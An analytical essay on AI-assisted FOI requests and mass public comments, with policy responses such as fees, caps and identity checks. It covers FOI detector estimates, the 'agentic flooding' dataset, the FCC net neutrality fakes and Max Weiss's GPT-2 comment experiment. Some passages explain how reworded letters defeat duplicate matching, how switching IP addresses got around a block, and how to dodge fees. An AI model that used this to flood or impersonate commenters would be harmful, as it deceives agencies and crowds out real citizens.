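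The share of requests flagged by the detector rose steeply from early 2023. Other evidence that does not depend on the detector also suggests a rise in AI use. The site gives users a template that begins "Dear" and ends "Yours faithfully", and about 94% of requests used to keep it. By the first half of 2025 only 86% did, which suggests that people were pasting whole letters over the template. If nothing else changed, this pasting accounts for about 8% of requests. The share of requests containing the phrase "statutory timeframe" rose from 0.02% to 2.1%.

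The detector may recognise only ChatGPT's habits and miss text by Claude or Gemini, and it is unclear how much editing would fool it. It may also flag human writing, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. Requests classed as human have also become longer, from an average of 135 words before ChatGPT to 160, either because the detector misses some AI text or because people's writing has changed. Flagged requests average 249 words, and many ask for five years of data, while human requesters typically ask for one to three.

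FOIA staff give lower estimates. From January to March 2026, the FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed 193 people who handle federal requests or recently did. Of these, 46% had received AI-generated requests, 4% had not, and 50% didn't know. Among those who had, 58% thought AI produced a tenth or less of their requests, and 26% thought it produced 11% to 25%. Using the middle of each range, this group's average is about 15%, or about 7% across all respondents if the others received none. These figures are guesses from people who chose to respond, and a response from a tiny agency counts as much as one from Homeland Security.

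The staff suspected AI when requests had odd or legalistic language, repeated errors, or slightly wrong legal citations, or when they arrived very quickly. One person described a hundred requests arriving within seconds. The committee points out that speed is a poor clue, because programs that send requests automatically and websites that generate request letters both existed long before chatbots. An office could count the Heritage Foundation's rapid requests as AI when a simple script had sent them.

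Some people who draft requests with ChatGPT would have written anyway, so counting the requests AI wrote would not show how many it caused. The 12% in the ICO's poll is probably the share of requesters whom AI had prompted to ask. If 12 in every 100 requests exist only because of AI, it has raised the total by about 14% (12 divided by 88). That is probably too high, because some of those people would have found FOI by themselves. A 14% increase would explain a good part of the 21% rise at British departments but only a small part of the 84% rise in American federal requests between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

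American appeals partly fit the Cabinet Office's experience that AI shows up more in complaints than in first requests. Appeals stayed between 14,400 and 15,600 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2023, rose to 20,115 in 2024, and then jumped by 59% to about 32,000, while requests rose by 14%. Nearly all of the last increase was at Homeland Security, where lawyers for people facing deportation have their own reasons to appeal. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records, which hears no immigration cases, expects about 6,000 appeals in 2026, up from roughly 3,000 in 2021. In Britain, complaints to the ICO about central government fell from 756 in 2023 to 672 in 2024, counting only those that departments knew of.

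### Eighty-four possible cases of flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt to find AI-driven surges, in FOI and elsewhere. It says agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. The definition covers chatbots, since most can now search the web. Flooding can be quantitative, meaning more requests, or qualitative, meaning longer or more complicated ones. The distinction matters in practice because a limit of five requests per person does nothing about a forty-page request.

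The researchers chose 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts, tax, public consultations and FOI. For each combination, a language model with web search suggested services that might be seeing a surge, which produced 2,288 candidates. One researcher removed 78. For each of the rest, a model gathered evidence and a second model criticised it, in up to five rounds, before the researcher decided whether to keep the case. The models cost about $200 to run.

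To stay in the dataset, a case had to meet three conditions. There had to be a plausible, specific way that AI made the service easier to use. Official statements or another good source had to show a change in demand that fitted this explanation, and a rising graph alone did not count. The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, also had to have attributed the change to AI.

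Only 84 cases in 11 countries passed the screening, fewer than one in 25 of those considered. The number of requests rose in 50 cases and their complexity rose in 76, including 42 where both rose. In the other 34 cases with more complex requests, a rise in numbers was not established. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people used AI to produce legal-sounding text with little effort and submitted it by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own.

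FOI is a minor part of the collection. The largest categories are courts and legal services (19 cases), regulatory complaints (10) and benefits (9). Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The FOI cases include Australia's federal system, where the government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees.

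Schmitz and colleagues say their data supports no causal or statistical claim. Their cases are all services where somebody had reported a problem, and they did not measure how many services have none. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. Officials also notice AI more easily in a rambling letter than in a short online form, which may be why qualitative flooding dominates the cases.

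They do argue that the cases are hard to dismiss together, because a sceptic would need to explain why so many separate officials and publications had made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the mistakes need not be independent. Everyone has heard of ChatGPT, its timing makes it an easy explanation, and a busy office benefits from blaming a cause outside its control. Chautauqua County would probably meet all three conditions, based only on a doubling in requests and an attorney's guess about the cause. The commentary that linked the British rise to ChatGPT might have met them too, although most of that rise came from requests for old soldiers' files. The dataset is good evidence that officials in many countries believe AI is adding to their work, and that they often have letters to support this belief, but how much work AI adds has not been measured.

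Even on the researchers' own reading, the strain so far is moderate, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets but no collapse.

### What a 14% rise does to a queue

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays, because the backlog grows every month that an office can't keep up. Suppose an FOI office receives 100 requests a month, can close only 100, and has none waiting. If requests rise by 14%, as they did for both American and British central government in 2025, 14 are left over each month, and after a year 168 are waiting. At 100 a month, the newest of them will wait about 1.7 months.

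If each request also takes 25% longer to answer, because it is broader or needs a letter to clarify it, the same staff can close only 80 a month (100 divided by 1.25). The office then falls behind by 34 requests a month, so after a year 408 people are waiting and the delay is 5.1 months.

| Change | Arrive each month | Closed each month | Waiting after a year | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
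| 14% more requests | 114 | 100 | 168 | 1.7 months |
| 16% fewer staff | 100 | 84 | 192 | 2.3 months |
| Each request takes 25% longer | 100 | 80 | 240 | 3.0 months |
| More requests that take longer | 114 | 80 | 408 | 5.1 months |
| All three changes | 114 | 67 | 562 | 8.4 months |

In this example, longer requests do more harm than extra ones, so qualitative flooding is worth taking seriously even where the number of requests is flat. The 25% is an assumption and is probably high for now. On WhatDoTheyKnow, the flagged requests are 56% longer than other recent ones. If 29% of an office's requests were that much longer and work grew in proportion to word count, the average request would take about 16% longer to handle. Scope matters more than length, though, since even a short request can cover years of emails.

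The Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, found that 25 large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while their backlogs grew by 27%. The Education Department lost 54% of its staff. Simple requests there took an average of 171 days in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The department received fewer than 300 requests a month, so a surge in requests is unlikely to explain the delay.

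Federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025 and closed 1,635,055, about 96% of that number. The difference of about 72,000 nearly matches the growth in the backlog. Agencies closed about 339 requests per full-time worker, up from 266 the year before. If they had kept their 2024 staff and matched that pace, they would have closed about 1.9 million requests and the backlog would have shrunk, though a larger staff under less pressure might have worked more slowly. Agencies can also close a request without answering it, and the share they granted in full fell from about 12% to under 10% that year.

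## Mass public comments before and after AI

An agency has to answer each FOI request separately, but it can answer matching public comments together. American agencies have long relied on this to cope with mass comment campaigns, in which one group gets many people to send the same or nearly the same letter. AI makes grouping letters harder because it can word each one differently at almost no cost. Agencies also usually can't tell whether the person named on a letter agreed to send it, a problem that predates AI.

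### How an agency handles comments

*What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles comments. Each proposed rule has a docket, an online folder that holds the proposal, the evidence behind it and the comments. When the comment period ends, staff or contractors group the letters from each campaign. They cut long comments into pieces and match each piece to the section of the rule it would change, so that the specialist on that section sees it. Then they group the pieces that make similar arguments and answer each group.

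EPA publishes its answers in the introduction to the final rule and in a separate document, which often lists the code numbers of the comments in each group. It can disregard comments that are off topic or vague, and it can simply disagree with one that offers no evidence. It must answer "significant" comments. That term has no authoritative definition, but EPA has mostly applied it to comments that are on topic and bring new data or a specific, reasoned argument. If EPA ignores a significant comment, a court can strike down the rule, so the agency's lawyers search the docket for signs that a sender plans to sue. Companies and large environmental groups write long technical comments partly to prepare for those lawsuits.

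Under these rules, a thousand copies of "Please withdraw this, it will raise my heating bill" contain one argument and no evidence, and EPA can answer them in a sentence. EPA tells the public on its website that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that few rules attract as many as 100,000 comments.

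*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI and administrative law, suggests that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, without treating each copy as separate technical evidence. That seems sensible, but it depends on the agency recognising the copies and on real people having sent them.

### Why differently worded letters are harder to sort

Software finds copied comments by comparing short runs of words. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of EPA rules, split comments into overlapping three-word sequences. It treated two comments as the same letter if they shared at least 70% of the distinct sequences found in either one. About a third of the comments that addressed a specific requirement belonged to groups of near-identical letters.

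A little rewriting defeats this test. The average campaign letter to the EPA has 223 words, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). Such a letter contains 221 three-word sequences, and changing one word alters the three sequences that include it. If a second copy differs in 13 scattered words, the two letters share 182 of 260 different sequences, exactly 70%, so the software still groups them. With 14 changed words, they share only 68%, and the software treats them as unrelated. A language model asked to put a letter in its own words would change far more than 14 words.

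For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies since 2016 and used similar matching to find duplicates. They warn that campaigns increasingly use software that reorders sentences or swaps in synonyms, which the matching misses. In a set of 10.8 million comments from Regulations.gov, the matching reduced 2.2 million comments, a fifth of the total, to 424 letters, each with at least 1,000 near-identical copies. If AI had reworded every copy, the agencies would have had 2.2 million apparently original comments to deal with in addition to the 7.9 million they already had.

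Somebody would then have to read the letters to find that they repeat one another. If it takes three minutes to read a letter and sort it by issue, 20,000 letters take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Tools that group comments by meaning can shorten this, but skimming is risky because the agency has to answer significant points, and one letter may contain a measurement it doesn't have. A model can also add a plausible statistic or court case to every letter, and staff have to check each one before they can ignore it.

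### Who is behind a letter

Sorting letters by their argument doesn't reveal where they came from. A resident who opposes a rule may ask a chatbot to help write an objection. A campaign may find thousands of people who agree with it and, with their permission, send a letter for each of them. Someone may also commit impersonation, with or without AI, by sending letters in the names of people who never agreed or who don't exist.

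People who get help from a chatbot or join a campaign have as much right to comment as people who hire a lawyer, though an agency learns little from a campaign's thousandth letter. A letter sent in someone else's name misleads the agency about who holds the view, even if its argument is good. An agency can disregard a comment that is clearly under a false name, but few false names are as obvious as "Elvis Presley," which appeared on comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017.

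*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) separates the issues in much the same way. The article grew out of a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. It concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulators "at this time" and reported no known evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. It appeared seven months before ChatGPT, when campaigns had to work much harder to produce thousands of convincing, different letters.

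### The FCC's net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking some websites or favouring others. Almost 22 million comments arrived by the deadline and another 3 million came later. Only about 6% were unique, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the system in the same second.

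Jeff Kao, a data scientist, analysed the text of the comments that year and found more than 17 million duplicates or close variants, as Fortune (2017) reported. Many came from legitimate campaigns that gave real people a standard text to send, so Kao didn't call them all fake. But more than a million comments in favour of repeal looked like the work of a program that filled slots in a template. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, shows how this worked. One sentence had eight slots with three interchangeable phrases for each, such as "I strongly" or "I want to", which gives 6,561 (3 to the power of 8) versions. An analyst who spots the slots can find every comment built from them.

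Investigators later found far more fakes than the text of the comments had revealed. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The broadband industry had secretly funded a campaign for repeal that relied on lead generators, which are companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. One contractor had promised to run adverts asking people to comment but instead used names and addresses stolen in a data breach, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Another company used a text program to generate more than a million comments.

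Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. By that account, the industry paid for a campaign of willing supporters, but its contractors impersonated people, which the letters alone would not have shown.

The attorney general also found 9.3 million comments supporting net neutrality filed under false identities. One college student submitted more than 7 million of them. Earlier analyses of the comments' text had suggested that nearly all the fakes favoured repeal.

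The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. There is little sign that the fake comments changed the result, since the agency had proposed the repeal itself. Unusually, its decision cited individual comments by number. An earlier study, which Spangher and colleagues used to test their matching, found only about 1,200 links between comments and the agency's responses, so nearly all of the 22 million comments, real or fake, left no direct trace in the FCC's reasoning.

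### Max Weiss's test

The fake FCC comments were crude enough that an analyst could later identify many of them. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether fakes written by a language model would escape detection. He chose Idaho's request for a waiver from federal rules, which would let the state require people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to work or report on work. Officials still had to invite comments on waiver requests, and courts had blocked similar waivers in three other states after officials failed to consider objections properly.

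Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on earlier waivers in 17 states and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year, on the edited comments. It generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop then pasted them one by one into the official form, with random pauses.

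After 897 submissions from the laptop, the site stopped loading for the program. The program switched to 20 internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the rest. The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the docket. When the comment period ended, Weiss withdrew them and gave the agency a list of them, along with the hidden tags he had put in each one.

Weiss also asked people recruited online to judge whether comments came from a bot or a human. The 108 who passed a screening test with obvious examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. But they read short comments one at a time and were not trained in Medicaid policy. An official with the whole docket might have done better, for instance by noticing that nine tenths of the bot's comments came from one address. The blocked connection suggests that such technical traces were a better clue than the prose.

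Many of the machine-written comments made arguments that had persuaded courts elsewhere, such as the number of people who would lose coverage. Others invented personal experience, including that of a social worker with more than 35 years in Idaho. An official could answer the coverage argument once for all the comments that made it, but the social worker's account is a factual claim that would matter if it were true. GPT-2 is primitive by current standards. Weiss discarded half of the output he read, whereas a current model would need no special training and would produce few comments he had to discard.

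### The campaign against a South Coast clean-air rule

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to shift homes from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees on gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually gets fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

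The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The Los Angeles Times established this from public records, and Government Technology reprinted its investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the firm. He is also a partner at a lobbying company whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, and he didn't answer questions about who had paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each sender wrote once, up to 4% of the people contacted responded, which is possible.

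The agency's staff had doubts about the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one message thanked the agency's executive director for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The agency therefore contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

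The three denials among five replies suggest that some letters went out without consent, but they give almost no basis for estimating how many of the 20,000 were false. The share of the sample who were impersonated could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had agreed to their letters, to 99%, if none had. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch and is considering a more aggressive check and a secure portal for comments. It would have learned more by telephoning a smaller random sample until most people had answered than by sending 172 messages.

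It isn't clear that AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times first suggested that it had, but Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that his company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Campaigners for the rules don't believe him. If he is right, what politicians often cite as an AI flood was an ordinary email campaign with some false names in it. Whether or not AI was used, three people had not heard of the letters sent in their names.

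Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and one changed vote would have meant a 6–6 tie. Klink claimed that the emails made "a massive difference", though he and CiviClick both have a commercial reason to think so. The board also faced opposition to the rules from almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Around 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents there were worried about cost.

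A board of elected and appointed members can give more weight to the number of comments than EPA's staff can, because it decides by voting and its members may have constituents to please. Mass comments may therefore matter more to local bodies, which also have fewer people to check them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not sent them. That campaign also involved CiviClick. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent the comments that regulators received in their names through another platform, Speak4.

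In March 2026 campaigners and state lawmakers called for a criminal investigation, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The episode also prompted SB 1159, a California bill that would let public bodies ignore comments from bots. At a hearing, the bill's sponsor conceded that AI-written text is hard to detect, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026).

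### Planning objections in Britain

British planning shows more clearly what happens when ordinary people use AI to write. An English council consults the public at two stages of its local plan, which sets out where new homes can go. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that Schmitz and colleagues use these consultations as one of two British examples of rising volume and complexity. As with FOI, they don't measure how much of the rise AI caused.

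The council has to summarise the main issues people raise, and a government inspector then examines the plan. Repeated objections therefore add little to the case, much as they do at EPA, but long ones still take staff time to read. If 50 residents each have a chatbot write ten pages about traffic, flood risk and earlier planning appeals, staff have 500 pages to read and a list of appeals to look up. Most of the 50 presumably live nearby and do object, so the council can't reasonably complain of deception, but it has more work than if they had all signed one petition.

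Planning Magazine describes an AI service in the UK that lets a citizen register an objection, for example to housing projects, and automatically sends it to every project under review. The sponsor of California's bill cited a British platform called Objector AI as built to drown governments in inauthentic comments. That description seems too broad, because a resident who uses AI to object to the building next door is doing what the consultation asks for. But someone who automatically objects to every scheme in the county is expressing one opinion, and a council could fairly give all those objections a single answer, as it would a form letter.

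### Whether mass comments change rules

The most detailed evidence on the influence of campaigns comes from EPA. Researchers compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments by companies and organisations, on 21 rules that the agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, but on average it cited an organisation's comment 14 times and a campaign's three times. The GW Regulatory Studies Center published the study's early results.

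The researchers also checked whether the final rule moved in the direction commenters had asked for on five points, including which businesses and substances it covered and when it took effect. The change matched the request 42% of the time for organisations and 26% for campaigns. Some of these matches are probably coincidence, since EPA may have planned the change anyway. The gap is also hard to interpret because campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated businesses wanted fewer requirements or later deadlines, and a later deadline is easier to grant. Still, if large numbers of comments had much influence, campaigns should have done better.

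Most campaigns were small. The median campaign had 408 letters, but a few enormous ones raised the average to 10,487.

Spangher and colleagues studied far more agencies and found that comments often shape the text of rules. Agencies used wording from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they rewrote and 26% of those matched to provisions they added. They adopted the substance of another 12% and 32%, respectively, in their own words. A language model made these judgements, and people who checked a sample agreed with 80% of the cases of direct borrowing. The percentages exclude provisions that agencies kept unchanged or dropped, so they overstate a typical comment's chance of influencing a rule. The study also counted each group of near-identical letters once, so it measures how often arguments succeed and can't show the effect of sending more copies.

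Large numbers of comments can still have a political effect. Gehrke and Paz note that administrators may consider the politics of a rule when public interest is high, and journalists like to cite large totals. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the total on Regulations.gov with a single comment. The form asked people who attached a file how many people it represented, and the site added their answer to the total, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

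### AI-written comments in American dockets

Energy projects and environmental rules have recently drawn many comments, often with help from automation and AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Spangher and colleagues did not try to identify AI-written comments, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of their share on federal dockets. A detector like the one that WhatDoTheyKnow's service manager built for FOI requests could estimate that share, but it couldn't show whether the senders had agreed to the comments. Screening with it would also throw out comments from real people who had used a chatbot.

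Spangher and colleagues asked five models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, to comment on the proposed rules from 558 dockets, and compared the models' points with those people had made. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a human one. GPT-5 mini suggested modifying the proposal in 86% of its points, compared with 44% for people, and opposed it outright in 5%, compared with 30% for people. Sixty per cent of its points were about procedure, compared with 16% for people, and it almost never argued from experience.

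The models also tended to agree most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. When GPT-4o mini and a commenter addressed the same point, they agreed 68% of the time if the commenter was from government and 38% if it was a union. Agreement for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, ranged only from 61% with unions to 68% with industry, so newer models may be more balanced. If many people let a chatbot choose their arguments as well as their words, the docket could still fill up with cautious procedural suggestions that few of them care about.

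The researchers also asked models to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a union, much as a campaign would tell a model which side to take. This changed the stance but hardly changed how often the models' points matched those in real comments. Most of the models also made three to six times as many points as before, and staff would have to consider each one. Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of its points that people had also made from 18% to 25%. A resident who wants help from a chatbot should therefore start by giving it facts of their own, such as a plumber's quote for replacing a gas heater. EPA likewise advises commenters to explain how they would be affected and to attach documents the agency may not have seen.

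## Fees, identity checks and legal limits on requests and comments

A comment that includes a plumber's quote is more useful to an agency than one that doesn't, but an official still has to find it among the others. Some governments have responded by making it harder to submit requests and comments. These obstacles, known as friction, include fees, identity checks, online puzzles and limits on the number of submissions. Britain has had several of these since its FOI law took effect in 2005. Australia's government proposed more in 2025, and California and Indiana changed their laws in 2026.

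Fees, identity checks and other hurdles burden everyone who submits a request or comment. They do more good than harm only if they burden someone who sends a thousand letters more than someone who sends one, which is hard to arrange when an agent can fill in forms all night.

### Charging for records

American federal agencies already charge for records by type of requester. Commercial requesters pay for copies and for the time staff spend searching for and reviewing records. Journalists and academic researchers pay only for copies. Everyone else pays for copies and searching, with the first 100 pages and two hours free. An agency can't charge a fee that would cost as much to collect as it brings in.

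Kwoka estimates that agencies recover under 5% of their costs from commercial requesters, probably in part because many commercial requests are too small to be worth billing. At that rate, a request that takes $200 of staff time would bring in less than $10, which is unlikely to deter a data company.

California considered much higher fees. In June 2026 Blanca Pacheco, a Democratic assemblymember, amended her bill AB 1821 to let agencies charge for search and review when they judged that a request served "commercial, trade, or profit interests". Agencies there can normally charge only for copies, at 10 to 50 cents a page. The proposed rates were $22 an hour for administrative time and $66 for professional time, CalMatters reported. Journalists, academics and government bodies would have been exempt. An agency could have asked anyone else to explain their purpose, and treated the request as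 commercial if they didn't answer "promptly", which the draft did not define.

The hours below are invented, but the rates are the bill's.

| Request | Staff time | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data company wants a list of this year's purchase orders | 30 minutes, clerk | $11 |
| Losing bidder wants to see the winning bid | 1 hour, clerk; 2 hours, lawyer | $154 |
| Tenant who missed the agency's email wants five years of inspection reports on her building | 6 hours, clerk; 4 hours, lawyer | $396 |

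The data company pays the least because it asks for something easy. If it sent 180,000 such requests a year, as SmartProcure and Pursuit each do, and every office charged $11, the bill would be about $2 million. The cost might make a company choose its targets more carefully, but one with $25 million from investors could pay it. The tenant would probably give up. Pacheco's office said it would amend the draft so that not every requester had to justify a request. But agencies would still have had to sort people by purpose, and anyone they sorted wrongly would have paid a lot.

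An agent can help a company avoid this kind of fee by making the company look like a publisher. Under federal law, anyone who gathers information of public interest, edits it into something new and distributes it counts as news media. Metric Media, which has a thousand automated news sites, could at least argue that it qualifies. A company could also pay a few hundred people to file requests as private citizens.

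Flat fees reduce demand. In 2003 Ireland introduced a €15 charge for requests about anything except the requester's own records, and its Information Commissioner reported the next year that such requests had fallen by about three quarters. The charge probably deterred some serious requests as well as frivolous ones. Ireland dropped it in 2014, and some of the 65% growth in Irish requests since then probably comes from people it had deterred.

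Australia's federal government abolished its A$30 application fee for freedom of information requests in 2010, then introduced a bill in September 2025 to allow fees again, except for people seeking their own records. The bill also proposed to end anonymous requests and to let agencies refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours to process. Ministers cited AI-generated requests as one reason. The conservative opposition and the Greens came out against the bill, which left it little chance in the Senate, and it had not become law by the end of 2025.

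A few American states restrict commercial use directly. Washington State bars agencies from releasing lists of individuals for commercial purposes. Arizona makes commercial requesters declare their purpose, lets agencies charge them more, and makes anyone who hides a commercial purpose liable for three times the fee. These rules suit lists of names, which have an obvious commercial use and less value to an auditor. They work badly for contracts and invoices, because an agency can't tell from a request what someone will do with a contract, and a company can copy it once a journalist has posted it. California law forbids agencies from limiting access based on the requester's purpose.

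### Ceilings on cost and number

Section 12 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets councils and most other bodies refuse a request on cost grounds if it would take more than 18 hours of work. Central government's limit is £600, or 24 hours. The limit covers time spent finding out whether the authority holds the information, locating it, retrieving it and extracting it, but not time spent reading the records for exemptions or blacking out names. A request for one long file full of personal details can therefore take weeks of work without reaching the limit.

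A cap on search time is probably the fairest limit in common use, because the authority doesn't have to guess who the requester is or why they are asking. It blocks the broad requests that agents tend to draft, such as a search of eleven years of email, but allows a request for a single invoice. It also blocks some serious investigations, especially where a council keeps its files so badly that any search takes days.

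Splitting a big request doesn't help much. An authority may add together requests for similar information that arrive within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, from one person or from people who seem to be acting together. An agent could split the email search into two halves of about 11 hours each, but the council could combine them and refuse both. To avoid this, the resident would have to wait about 12 weeks before asking for the second half. But section 12 would not apply to fifty requests on unrelated subjects, even if each took 17 hours, for a total of 850.

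Illinois limits the number of requests more directly. Its law defines a "recurrent requester" as someone who has sent the same public body 50 requests in a year, 15 in 30 days or seven in a week. The body can take 21 working days to reply to these requesters, instead of the usual five. Requests for news reporting or academic research don't count towards these limits. An early version of AB 1821 would similarly have imposed a fee on any request that took more than two hours of searching, and on anyone whose requests took more than ten hours in a month, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026).

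Rules like these can restrain one determined person who writes to one town hall, but not a company that writes to every town hall once. No sensible limit would catch SmartProcure's quarterly letters to Panton, Vermont. Limits on the number of requests also encourage longer ones, since ten questions in one request count once. They also depend on knowing that two requests came from the same sender, which Max Weiss's program hid by switching internet addresses.

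### Refusing vexatious requests

Section 14 of the UK Act lets an authority refuse a vexatious request, or one that substantially repeats the same person's earlier request too soon. The leading case concerned Alan Dransfield, who asked Devon County Council about lightning protection on a footbridge. His request was short and polite, but it followed years of correspondence with the council on related subjects. In 2012 the Upper Tribunal defined a vexatious request as a manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use of the right to ask. It told decision-makers to consider the burden on the authority, the requester's motive, the value of the request, and any harassment or distress to staff.

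Polite wording from an agent doesn't make a campaign of harassment acceptable, because the requester's history counts. Heavy AI use doesn't make a request vexatious, since none of the four considerations concerns how somebody wrote it. An authority can also use section 14 to refuse a single request that would be grossly oppressive to process, such as one for a long file full of personal details, but the regulator sets a high bar for that.

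Here too, someone can get around the limit by starting again under another name. Residents with a real grievance, who write often because nobody has answered them properly, can't do this. If a council wrongly calls one of them vexatious, they can complain to the regulator, but they join the same long queue as everyone else.

AB 1821's June draft would instead have let agencies ask a court to find that a requester had "malicious intent". Requesters who lost would have paid the hourly fees. Pacheco doubted that cities would sue often, because the sums were so small. But the draft also suspended the agency's duty to respond while the case was pending, so an agency could have delayed an unwelcome request for months by filing a petition, even if it eventually lost. CalMatters reported that California would have been the first state to give agencies this power explicitly. Many local governments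 have sued over requests they considered vexatious, but they have largely lost.

### Names, addresses and puzzles

Identity checks are more useful for comments than for FOI requests, because a record such as a contract is the same whoever asks for it. For FOI requests, they mainly help an office enforce other rules, such as a limit on the number of requests or a fee for people outside its jurisdiction.

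Indiana's House Enrolled Act 1360 combines several of these measures. John Wilson, Allen County's government affairs director, drafted it after two years of growing bulk requests, many of which seemed "suspiciously non-human", according to WBOI's *New public records access bill prioritizes human over AI requests* (2026). The governor signed it on 4 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Indiana House Bill 1360* (2026). The State of Indiana's *Overview of APRA Changes under HEA 1360* says agencies may now set up online portals that confirm a requester is a real person, verify their address and check whether they live in Indiana.

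The State of Indiana's *Statutory Additions under HEA 1360* also allows agencies to give priority to residents and to requests for "civic, journalistic, academic, or personal use". Agencies may charge for requests from out-of-state entities or automated systems, and may delay them "as necessary to prevent disruption of core agency functions". A request from an Indiana resident's agent about local spending falls into both groups, as does one from a national newspaper. Since both provisions are optional, the agency can choose whether to prioritize or delay such a request. It can also waive the fee if the request serves the public interest.

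Putting automated requests at the back of the queue is milder than refusing them, but it doesn't reduce the work. If the office that receives 114 requests a month and can close 100 puts 14 automated requests last each month, the other 100 people get their answers on time. After a year 168 requests are still waiting, the same number as without ranking, but all of them are from the senders at the back. That seems reasonable if the office has correctly identified the data companies. If some of the 14 are from a reporter in Chicago, the reporter may never get an answer.

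The harshest provision lets an agency decline to respond if it "suspects" data scraping or phishing, or thinks that replying electronically might endanger its systems. According to Indiana Courts (2026), an agency that does this must report the request and its reason to the public access counselor, a state official. These reports create a record of how agencies use the power, which few other limits do. But suspicion is a low standard, and it is unclear what counts as scraping when someone has asked in writing for a copy of a public record.

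In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously let Virginia limit its records law to its own citizens. One plaintiff ran a California business that collected property records for clients, and the other was a former Virginia resident who wanted records about his own child support case. Outsiders get round residency rules by having a local person file the request. MuckRock has long matched its users with volunteers for this purpose, and a company can hire someone.

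Anonymity matters to people such as a civil servant asking about their own department or a woman who doesn't want a former partner to find her town. Australia's proposed ban on anonymous requests would have affected them more than people running agents, who can give a real name without losing anything. British law already requires a name, though authorities rarely ask for proof of it.

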